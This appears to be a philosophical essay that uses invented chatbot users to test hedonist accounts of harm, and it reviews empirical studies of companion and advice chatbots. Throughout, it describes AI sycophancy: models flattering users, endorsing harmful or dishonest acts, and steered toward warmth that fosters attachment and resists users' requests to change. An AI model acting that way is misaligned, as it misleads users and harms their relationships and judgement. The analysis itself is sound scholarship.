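# Enjoyable but harmful AI interactions as a test of hedonism about harm

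## Hedonism about harm and what would count against it

Some people enjoy talking to AI chatbots in ways that seem to be bad for them. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain or displeasure is bad in itself, have to explain how that could happen. Owen, an invented user, writes short stories in the evenings. He used to read them to a writing group, where people he liked told him that his endings did not work. Now he pastes them into a chatbot and gets a paragraph of praise for each one. He enjoys these evenings more than he enjoyed the group, and after a few months he stops going to it. His stories do not improve, though he thinks they have.

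Researchers call the chatbot's habit sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant. Many people will feel that Owen has lost something by it, but they may disagree about what. Perhaps he will have a bad winter, when the magazines reject his stories and he has nobody to complain to. Or perhaps the loss has already happened, because he no longer has his friends or a true picture of his work, and those mattered whatever he felt about them. A hedonist can accept the first explanation but has to reject the second.

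### Well-being, ill-being and harm

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, while it remains an open question whether giving it was good for the donor. As philosophers use the term, well-being can also be negative. For someone in terrible agony that will never lift, life is worse than no life at all.

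Ill-being is the negative side of well-being. Kagan, in *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, describes it as whatever directly contributes to a life's going badly, or less well. "Directly" separates what is bad in itself from what is bad because of its effects. Almost everyone thinks a headache is bad in itself, whereas a lost train ticket is bad because of its effects, such as a fine or a missed dinner. Much of the disagreement about Owen depends on this distinction. Everyone might agree that leaving the writing group was bad for him. A hedonist treats the loss like the lost ticket and asks how much pleasure it will deprive him of. A critic thinks it made his life worse at once, before it had deprived him of any pleasure.

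Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, start from the idea, which many writers on the subject seem to share, that to harm someone is somehow to affect their well-being for the worse. Harm in this sense is different from wrongdoing. A hailstorm can harm a farmer without wronging anyone, and a company may wrong a customer with a lie that leaves him no worse off.

### Hedonism as a sum

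For a hedonist, the whole of a person's well-being comes from how their experiences feel. Jeremy Bentham gave the simplest version, in which each pleasure and each pain counts according to its intensity and its duration. Written as a sum:

*well-being = total pleasure (intensity × duration) − total displeasure (intensity × duration)*

The result is the person's hedonic balance over the chosen period. Suppose an evening of praise gives Owen an hour of pleasure at intensity 6, and he then lies awake for half an hour with a vague unease at intensity 2. The evening contributes 6 − 1 = 5. No instrument measures these intensities, but the arithmetic shows what the total includes and excludes. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* gives a continuous version, in which a person's well-being between two times is the integral of their well-being at each moment over that interval.

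Displeasure covers more than pain. Gregory (2015), in *Hedonism*, mentions nausea, depression, a severe itch that one cannot scratch and a sandwich full of sand. None of these exactly hurts, but all are bad to undergo. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, makes the same point with dizziness, fatigue and hunger. This matters a good deal for chatbot users, because the displeasures to look for in their case are seldom pains. A hedonist should also count loneliness, boredom, restlessness when the app is closed and a flat mood the next morning.

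Hedonism about well-being does not favor immediate pleasure over later pleasure, although the everyday word "hedonist" suggests someone who lives for tonight. In Gregory's example, a person who works long, miserable hours to pay for an early retirement of peaceful contemplation may be promoting their own well-being very efficiently. Hedonists can also hold that pleasure is the only thing that is good for people without accepting the claim about motives that people always pursue their own pleasure. So even on hedonism, the fact that a user keeps going back to a chatbot does not show that the chatbot is good for them.

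Bentham ranked pleasures only by how strong they are and how long they last. John Stuart Mill wanted to add quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare would outweigh any amount of basic animal pleasure. Critics have long replied that Mill abandoned hedonism by doing so, because something other than pleasantness then determines how much a pleasure is worth.

To support the sum, Gregory asks readers to think of a time when their lives were going badly but they felt great, which is hard to do. He also describes a man whose brother has emigrated to Australia and is no longer in contact with him. In a single day the brother enjoys a party, breaks his arm, learns that he is dying of cancer and then learns that the doctors can cure it. If the brother's fortunes were part of the man's own well-being, the man's life would have got better and worse several times that day without his noticing,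 which seems incredible. Hedonists say the same about Owen. If the truth about his stories never reaches him in any form, it is not obvious how it could have affected his life. Gregory is cautious about the example because it relies on the principle that whatever affects our well-being must show up in our experience. That principle is so close to hedonism that it may persuade only those who already accept the view.

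### Harm as a subtraction

To get from well-being to harm, most philosophers compare. On the comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Carlson (2018) states the standard version for overall harm, which asks whether the person would have been better off on balance. As a subtraction:

*harm of an event = well-being without the event − well-being with it*

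A positive result is a harm and a negative result is a benefit. The subtraction can be used with any theory of what well-being consists in. A hedonist subtracts one hedonic balance from another, and other theorists use whatever they think makes a life go well.

Comparing a person's condition before and after an event can give the wrong answer about whether the event harmed him. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman imagines a patient whose disease is making him steadily worse. A treatment slows his decline but doesn't stop it, so he is worse off after the treatment than before, even though it helped him. Similarly, if a chatbot's heavy users have grown lonelier over a year, that doesn't show the chatbot harmed them, because they might have grown lonelier still without it. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing patients who had a treatment with patients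 who did not. The comparative account applies the same idea to a single life, comparing how a person fares with how he would have fared otherwise.

But "without it" can mean several things. Suppose Owen's next five years with the flattering chatbot have a hedonic balance of 500, and the alternatives have the invented balances below.

| What Owen has instead | Hedonic balance without the flattering chatbot | Harm done by the flattering chatbot |
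|---|---|---|
| No AI, and evenings alone with the television | 450 | −50 (a benefit) |
| An honest AI, with less praise and better endings | 500 | 0 |
| Human company, back at the writing group | 560 | 60 |

Owen's evenings and the theory of well-being are the same in every row, so the answer changes only because the comparison does.

Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, accepts this result. On his analysis, to claim harm is always to claim, explicitly or implicitly, that one event rather than another left the person worse off. The same event can therefore harm a person relative to one alternative but not relative to another. Once the alternative is fixed, whether the event harmed the person is as objective as any other question about what would have happened. Alastair Norcross goes further. According to Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm*, he holds that we can say only that an act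 is worse for someone than one specific alternative and better than another, never simply that it harms them. Eggleston argues against him that we can say an act simply harms someone.

If people are harmed whenever some alternative would have been better for them, almost everybody is harmed all the time. Northcott adapts a case from Fred Feldman in which a person lives happily in one country but would have been happier in another, and notes that the comparison could extend to worlds without ageing or disease. He avoids this problem by asking about a particular event and what would most probably have happened without it. For Owen, the comparison can then be with television, or with the writing group if he would really have gone, but not with a wise and tireless AI tutor that nobody has built.

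Even comparing an act with its most probable alternative can give odd results. In one of Johansson and Risberg's cases, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes when he would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than he would have been, so the comparative account implies that the Joker did not harm him, though he plainly did. In another case, Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs when he would otherwise have given him an even better set, and the account implies that the gift harmed Robin. Similarly, the account implies that a company does not harm users by releasing a flattering chatbot if it would otherwise have released a more manipulative one, but does harm them by releasing a decent chatbot if it would otherwise have released a superb one.

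Immerman concludes that the comparison should be with something neutral, and he picks inaction, so an act harms a person if they would have fared better had the agent left them alone. For a company selling a chatbot, that suggests comparing with the row with no AI. Johansson and Risberg drop the comparison and define harming as adversely affecting someone's well-being, a notion they don't analyze further. Wingårdh, in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), argues that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that he would not have been. Owen's may be such a case. Without the chatbot he might have gone back to the group, watched television or taken up running, and perhaps nothing about him determines which he would have done.

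Northcott's proposal to name the contrast seems the most useful of these for chatbots, because we can follow it without deciding which analysis of harm is correct. "The chatbot harmed him" then becomes "the chatbot left him worse off than an honest one would have" or "the chatbot left him worse off than his friends would have". These claims require different evidence, and a critic who switches between them can make hedonism look worse than it is.

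### Other theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, one of which is hedonism. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) traces this division to Derek Parfit. Under either of the other two, Owen can be worse off even if he never feels it, but each requires an assumption to reach that conclusion.

According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Owen wants to write good stories, not merely to feel that he has, so the praise leaves his desire unfulfilled. Desire theorists usually count a frustrated desire as bad for the person, just as a satisfied one is good. The simple version of the theory has trouble with desires that are not worth having. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy easily.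 If we judge a life by adding up its satisfied desires, the addict's life is a fine one. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to what a person wants for their life as a whole, and others count only what the person would want if fully informed. Whether the praise is harmful then depends on the particular user. If Owen knew all the facts and still preferred the praise to the craft, a desire theorist would have no grounds for saying that it harms him.

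An objective list theorist holds that several things are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Knowledge and friendship appear on many lists, and Owen now has less of both, so on this view he is worse off even if learning this wouldn't bother him. People dislike this implication because it seems high-handed to tell a contented man that his life lacks something he does not miss. One reply is a hybrid view, which says that friendship or knowledge benefits a person only when they also enjoy or want it. A list of goods also leaves open what is bad for a person. Rice, in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, for instance, denies that false beliefs and unhealthy relationships are bad in themselves, though he allows that they can prevent a person from having the goods.

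Perfectionism is the view that well-being consists in developing and exercising central human capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as one explanation of why certain things belong on the objective list. On this explanation, knowledge is good for us because acquiring it is part of human nature. A perfectionist would point out that Owen could once tell a weak ending from a strong one, or was learning to, and that the praise has led him to stop practising. The perfectionist must assume that this capacity is central enough to count, and that its decline makes his life worse even if nothing he cares about ever depends on it.

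### Three claims that cannot all be true

The disagreement between hedonists and their critics over cases like Owen's can be stated as three claims, each with some appeal.

- An event harms a person only if it leaves them with less well-being than they would otherwise have had.
- A person's well-being is nothing but their hedonic balance.
- Some interactions with AI harm users without lowering their hedonic balance.

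These claims are inconsistent. Any interaction covered by the last claim harms the user, so by the claim about loss it leaves the user with less well-being. Since well-being is only hedonic balance, the interaction must lower the user's hedonic balance, but by the last claim it does not. The contradiction holds only if the interaction is compared with the same alternative throughout. Someone might judge that Owen was harmed because he could have been with his friends, and that his hedonic balance was not lowered because he would otherwise have watched television. Those two judgments are compatible, so they do not refute hedonism about harm.

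Giving up the link between harm and loss does little for a hedonist, even though the tear gas case gives some reason to do so. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) describes non-comparative accounts as holding that being badly off constitutes harm, whatever the alternative would have been. For a hedonist, being badly off still means feeling bad. She can now say that a chatbot harmed someone by causing an hour of anxiety which other pleasures outweighed, but not that it harmed someone who felt fine throughout. Johansson and Risberg's account leaves her with the same problem, because if well-being is only a matter of feelings, then only changes in feeling can affect it adversely. To call a contented user harmed while keeping hedonism, one would have to separate harm from well-being altogether, and then explain why anybody should want to avoid harm for their own sake.

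A critic who rejects the claim that well-being is only hedonic balance must say what else counts, and her answer will apply well beyond chatbots. If false beliefs about one's own talent make a life worse, or keep it from being better, they also do so for people whose kind friends flatter them. She must also accept that a life can get worse without the person noticing, as with the brother in Australia.

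Gregory discusses an intermediate position, on which pleasure is still the only good but its value depends on its object, so that pleasure in something true counts for more than pleasure in something false. Owen's delight in stories he wrongly thinks excellent would then add less to his well-being than if they were excellent. But two people who feel exactly alike could differ in well-being, and Owen could no longer tell from his feelings alone how well he was doing. Hedonism was originally attractive largely because it ruled out both possibilities.

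Most committed hedonists will deny the claim about AI, and they can do so in two ways. They may argue that the user's hedonic balance does fall, either later or through a mild displeasure that nobody asked about. This is a factual claim that studies can help test. Or they may grant that the balance does not fall and conclude that the user has not been harmed, even if we feel otherwise. They then need to explain why we feel that way. They could say that people who value friendship and truth for their own sake tend to end up with more pleasure than people who chase pleasure directly. On this view, the habit of mind that makes us wince at Owen is worth having, even though it misleads us in his case.

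### The condition for a fair test

Hedonism can account for a pleasant hour that causes later misery, such as a hangover. If Owen's evenings with the chatbot lead to many rejection letters and several lonely winters, his hedonic balance is lower than it would have been at the writing group. A hedonist can then say that the chatbot harmed him, and by how much, without treating truth or friendship as good in themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes that well-being concerns lives, and that someone trying to maximize net pleasure over a life can properly count displeasure that comes years later. A case counts against hedonism only if the user seems worse off even though their long-run hedonic balance is no lower than it would have been under the relevant alternative.

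Whether an event harms someone depends on the period considered as much as on the alternative it is compared with. Northcott discusses the hero of a 1970s television series whose legs are shattered in an accident and replaced with bionic ones that make him faster than before. The accident harmed him over the following weeks but benefited him over his life as a whole. Chatbots may instead benefit users first and harm them later, so a better mood after a twenty-minute conversation is evidence only about that short period.

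Hedonists can add that pleasure that depends on a mistake is fragile, since the truth may come out, and so the mistake is a bad risk even while it feels good. Gregory doubts that this reply saves hedonism, and he answers it with a case that removes the risk. He starts with a businessman who is delighted with his life only because he does not know that his colleagues think him incompetent, that his wife is unfaithful and that his children do not respect him. He then turns the man into an astronaut on a one-way mission, already out of contact with the human race, who enjoys the same thoughts and will never learn the truth. Many people still think that the astronaut's life lacks something. One can change Owen's case in the same way by supposing that he never sends a story to a magazine, that the chatbot stays available and agreeable for as long as he lives, and that he dies pleased with his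 work.

Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, recommends comparing two lives that are identical in experience, one of them spent inside Robert Nozick's imaginary pleasure simulator. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out his argument as follows: one of the two people has higher welfare; if hedonism were true, he would not; so hedonism is false. They also note a stipulation that avoids confounding the comparison: nobody cares about or depends on the person in the simulator. Lin claims only that such a comparison gives some reason to reject hedonism, not that it decisively refutes it. For Owen, the matching life would feel the same from start to finish, but the praise would come from readers who mean it.

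Real users do not come in pairs like that, and nobody has followed them from their first conversation to the end of their lives. A critic with a month of steady mood scores therefore cannot assume that the following years were steady too. A hedonist also cannot assume that misery will follow whenever a case looks awkward for the theory, because no evidence could count against a theory defended that way. If later displeasure is likely, it should be possible to say what kind it would be and roughly when it would appear.

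The judgement that the user is worse off needs as much care as the figures. Hedonists suspect that in cases of deception, our disapproval of the deceiver affects how we judge the victim's life. Gregory finds that explanation too weak for the businessman, whose life seems less than enviable even if we consider only how it goes for him. Still, the suspicion is reasonable to check in each case. Owen's old friends may miss him, and the company that built the chatbot may have treated him shabbily, but neither fact settles whether his own life is going worse.

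## A month of daily conversation with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how people's enjoyment, attachment and health change when a chatbot acts as if it were looking for a friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports their two trials, with 3,534 UK adults in all. In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

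### How the researchers set the friendliness

The team calls a chatbot "relationship-seeking" if it jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have experiences of its own, confides in the user and shows an interest in their relationship. A relationship-avoiding chatbot is formal and impersonal.

The easy way to get a warm chatbot is to write it an instruction, but a user can undo that by asking it to behave differently. The team changed the calculations inside the model instead. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers turns the words so far into long lists of numbers. The researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a distant reply to the same message. From these they worked out one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector. Adding it at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely:

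*steered numbers = ordinary numbers + λ × steering vector*

The multiplier λ controls how friendly the model is. At 0 the model behaves as it normally would, and the trials used five settings from −1 to +1. The main results compare the two friendly settings (above 0) with the two distant ones (below 0). When the researchers had users ask for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model's friendliness changed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while that of models given only a written instruction changed by about four points.

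Raising λ also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as λ went from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. People with a friendly version therefore probably got more agreement as well as more warmth, and the trials cannot separate their effects.

Each participant kept one setting throughout. The researchers also randomly assigned each person a topic, either personal matters or UK policy, and a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

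### Enjoyment faded and attachment grew

After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot on a 100-point scale from boring to engaging. The friendly versions led the distant ones by 11 points in the first session and by 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the distant ones rose at about the same rate. If both trends had continued in a straight line, they would have crossed about twelve sessions later, but participants still rated the friendly versions more engaging when the trial ended.

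Participants who discussed personal matters recorded their mood before and after each conversation. The friendly versions improved it by an extra 2.5 points or so on average over the month, but this effect also faded as the sessions went on. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) had already found that brief chats with an AI raise happiness in the moment, so the fading is the new finding. People never found the friendly versions more helpful than the distant ones.

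Attachment, however, increased. At the end of each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which the researchers used to measure separation distress. Scores were 6 points higher with the friendly versions. They rose over the month in every condition, and faster with the friendly versions, though most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations. People who had used a friendly version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, but a single session had no such effect. Over the same four weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the AI.

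People's reports of their own attachment may be unreliable, so the researchers also measured behavior. At the end, participants could either leave or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to their chatbot. In the month-long trial, 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session. Friendliness does not fully explain why people stayed, because many who used the most distant version of the chatbot did too.

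A chatbot's memory of the user also doesn't seem to explain much of the growing closeness. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Changes in how close, competent and useful the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use, and less from whether it had personal information about them.

### Liking and wanting

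Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it, which can persist as the pleasure fades. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge built a theory of addiction on this distinction. They propose that repeated drug use makes certain brain circuits hypersensitive, so reminders of the drug trigger increasingly strong urges. Different circuits produce the pleasure. The urges can return for years after a person stops taking the drug, according to *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*

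Kirk and colleagues looked for the same separation in individual participants. They estimated whether each person's liking, measured by the daily ratings, and wanting, measured by the weekly sadness scores, rose or fell over the month. Participants divided as follows.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers worry about the 23% of all participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure includes people who had a distant chatbot. The friendly versions added about one such person for every 23 users. There was one more for every 11 among people who discussed personal matters with a friendly version than among people who discussed policy with a distant one.

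These figures need some caution because the sorting depends only on direction. A person whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone who was bored and could not stop. Sadness at an ending is also not quite the same as an urge to go back. The top left cell, meanwhile, may not be as healthy as it looks. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that the theory never required liking to fall, only that wanting outgrow it, and that there is little evidence that liking usually falls in addiction. Some of the 45% may have enjoyed the chatbot a little more each week and wanted it a great deal more.

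### No gain in health, compared with what?

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. The researchers combined the answers into a score for emotional health and a score for social health, and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily vary. Users of the friendly and distant versions differed by 0.00 (±0.05) standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 (±0.06) in social health, so friendliness had no discernible benefit or harm. The only difference that stood out was that people who spent the month on personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who spent it on policy.

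All of these comparisons are between uses of a chatbot, because the trial had no group that went without AI. The nearest substitute is a group that had one session in a separate trial. Compared with that group, people who discussed policy for a month had slightly better emotional health (by 0.09 standard deviations), while people who discussed personal matters had about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. But they did not randomly assign people between the month-long and single-session trials, and people who agree to a month of daily sessions may differ from those who agree to one. Adjusting for starting scores only partly deals with that.

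Participants also spent little time with the chatbot. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes in a month, which is hardly enough to displace a friendship. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it. Steering requires that access, but the model is far smaller than the leading commercial systems. A model that converses better might take longer to become dull or might leave people more attached, and the trial can't establish which.

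### What the pleasant evenings might have cost

These results are not much of a problem for hedonists. The friendly chatbot was pleasant, but the pleasure faded while people kept wanting to use it. On hedonism, their continued wanting does not show that the chatbot was good for them. If they lost anything, a hedonist can explain the loss as the pleasure they gave up by not spending that time on something else.

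Ruth, another invented user, has moved to a new city and has her evenings free. She could spend them with a companion AI, a chatbot used for friendship, romance or emotional support, or she could join a quiz team. Evenings with the companion start at 5 units of pleasure and decline steadily to 3 over the first 20. Evenings with the team start at 3, because she doesn't know anyone, and rise steadily to 5 over the same period. Both choices average 4 units an evening, so each totals 80. If each then stays at its final level for 20 more evenings, the companion adds 60 units and the team adds 100. The companion's total is then 140 units, 40 fewer than the team's 180.

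The table adds a third option, television at a steady 2.5 units an evening, and an earlier assessment date. The harm columns use the comparative account, so a negative figure is a benefit.

| Period | Companion | People | Television | Harm compared with people | Harm compared with television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 evenings | 45 | 35 | 25 | −10 | −20 |
| First 20 evenings | 80 | 80 | 50 | 0 | −30 |
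| All 40 evenings | 140 | 180 | 100 | 40 | −40 |

Someone who interviewed Ruth after ten evenings would conclude that the companion was the best thing to have happened to her since the move. After forty evenings, it has harmed her if she would otherwise have joined the quiz team, but has benefited her more than ever if she would otherwise have watched television.

Ruth has no bad evenings in the table, and she might never notice the missing 40 units. Her loss is still compatible with what hedonists tend to say, that whatever affects our well-being must show up in our experience. The two courses her life could take feel different, even though she lives through only one and cannot compare them.

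This reply is too easy to make, because one can always imagine a more enjoyable evening. The hedonist needs evidence that participants would otherwise have spent the time with other people and found it more rewarding. Kirk and colleagues cannot provide that evidence, because their participants never had a choice between the chatbot and other people.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, and the AI did no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Loneliness fell by around nine percent among those who texted a fellow student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness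 Than Talking to a Chatbot*. This fits the quiz team's side of the table, though loneliness is only one part of a hedonic balance.

The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) questions that experiment because the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered anything from one day to the next. The review also cites a study in which an AI companion eased loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, and another in which students who had a wellness companion for six weeks improved more than students without one. So talking to a person is not always more rewarding than talking to a chatbot.

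*Living with AI Companions* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether companions replace people. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being, as we would expect if the opportunity-cost reply is right. But the study didn't assign people to use companions, so those who were already losing touch with friends may have been more likely to keep talking to a chatbot.

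Ruth could also lose pleasure without missing an evening at the quiz. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with one that stayed neutral in a three-week randomized study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. People who had the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. If that lower satisfaction means less enjoyment, a hedonist can count it as a direct harm from the chatbot. The hedonist must then value Ruth's evenings with people as they would have been if she had never used the chatbot, because using their reduced value would hide part of the harm.

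### A growing want that is always satisfied

A simple desire theory adds up a person's satisfied desires, weighted by their strength. It has more trouble than hedonism with the people who wanted the AI more while liking it less. By the fourth week, such a person wants the conversations more than she did in the first, and she has one every weekday. On the simple theory, each conversation therefore does her more good than the last, although she enjoys it less. Her case is a milder version of Parfit's example of an addict who wakes each morning craving a drug.

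One reply is that an urge is not the kind of desire that matters for well-being. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that psychologists often put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from the everyday sense, because the urge need not involve a conscious goal. A gambler can have an urge to play a slot machine while wanting, in the everyday sense, to go home. If only everyday desires count, satisfying the urge does him no good.

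This works better for the gambler than for Kirk's participants. The researchers asked people whether they were sad that the week's conversations were over and how likely they were to look for AI companionship in future, but did not measure urges or brain activity. Someone who answers yes to the first question and "very likely" to the second seems to want more conversations in the ordinary way.

A desire theorist would do better to consider the person's life as a whole or her informed preferences. If Ruth saw the table, she might say she would rather have had the quiz team. The companion would then have frustrated a larger desire while satisfying a small one every evening. But this assumes that Ruth has that larger desire, or would have it if informed.

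It may also matter where the desire came from. Kirk and colleagues write that the AI people want tomorrow may depend partly on the AI they use today. Some desire theorists will want to discount a desire for a product that the product itself created. They would need to explain why, since friends, teachers and brass bands also give people new desires. The best explanation may be that the person would not endorse this desire on reflection, which brings back the question of what she would want if she were informed.

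At the end of the month, people also lost something they had come to want. Hedonists and desire theorists would both count distress at losing a companion against the chatbot, but a user who could keep talking would not feel that distress.

The trial gives objective list theorists less evidence of harm than one might expect. Participants' social health did not differ between the friendly and distant versions, so there is no sign that the friendlier chatbot damaged anyone's friendships. To call the month harmful to friendship, a list theorist must assume that heavier use would crowd friendships out. The friendly versions did leave people about 5 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI systems are actually conscious. On a list that includes knowledge, this makes them worse off only if the belief is mistaken.

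### Following advice without lasting gain

Good advice from a chatbot might have a lasting benefit even though a pleasant chat does not. Several of the same researchers tested this in a separate UK trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 adults talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, at the time one of the most widely used chatbots. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

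By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed its advice. People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake, and over 60% reported following even the advice with the most serious consequences.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, sleep, physical symptoms and social life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the lift from the hobby chat had worn off and the difference between the groups had gone (estimate −0.02, range −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies.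 This may only be because people who are ready to change something tend both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

The trial had no group that went without conversation, so it cannot show whether the two kinds of chat were equally useful or equally useless. Its figures for following advice are also self-reported. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, observed an actual decision: how much of a possible £97 lottery prize participants chose to give to charity after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants found the AI much more convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's suggestions had drifted toward what its users already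 had in mind. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the full £97 every time, but in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested.

If something similar happened in the UK trial, many people may have followed advice to do what they would have done anyway, which would help explain why so many followed it with so little effect on their well-being. For a hedonist, the conversations about problems were about as good for people as a chat about hobbies, apart from a slightly worse first day. A desire theorist would need to know whether the advice got people what they wanted. Someone who asked about a failing relationship presumably wanted to mend it or get out of it, but the researchers asked whether following the advice had made people feel better.

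## Flattering advice in a personal quarrel

Martin, another invented user, did not go to his brother's fiftieth birthday dinner. He was tired, and he texted to say so an hour after it had started. His brother has not spoken to him since. Martin describes this to a chatbot and asks whether he did anything wrong. It answers that he was right to look after himself and that a brother who cared about him would understand. Martin feels much better and decides to wait for his brother to get in touch.

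*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 US participants in total, on how advice like this affects people's view of a quarrel. Each compared a flattering reply, which endorsed what the person had done, with a critical reply, which disapproved of it.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. The quarrels came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. In every case the researchers used, the voters had decided that the writer was in the wrong. In one experiment, participants who read the flattering reply felt 62% more in the right than those who read the critical one, and were 28% less willing to make amends. In the other, they felt 43% more in the right and were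 21% less willing to make amends. A warm tone had no more effect on these answers than a machine-like one, and it made no difference whether the researchers said the reply came from a person or an AI.

### The live-chat experiment

In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about 10% less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their behavior, a difference of about half a point.

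They also rated the advice's quality 9% higher, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. These ratings don't measure pleasure directly, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt better after talking to an affirming chatbot than after talking to a neutral one.

Flattery alone may not account for these differences, because the experiment had no neutral chatbot. The flattered participants may have become surer of themselves, the criticized ones less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral comparison in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, and found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two results are compatible because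 blame and willingness to apologize are different measures, but criticism probably explains part of the gap in the live chat.

It is also unclear how many of the 800 had anything to apologize for. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explained in a 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that they had deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone. Nobody voted on who was in the wrong. Some participants may have been right to stand firm, in which case the flattering chatbot gave them the better advice.

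### How often chatbots take the user's side

Before the experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested how readily 11 models endorse what a user has done. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, and seven were open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On average, the 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

That figure combines three sets of questions. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. They sided with the writer in 51% of the forum quarrels in which the voters had not. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The combined figure appears to be the average of these three gaps, which would make it a difference in percentage points; it could hardly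 be a ratio, since the human rate for the forum quarrels was zero.

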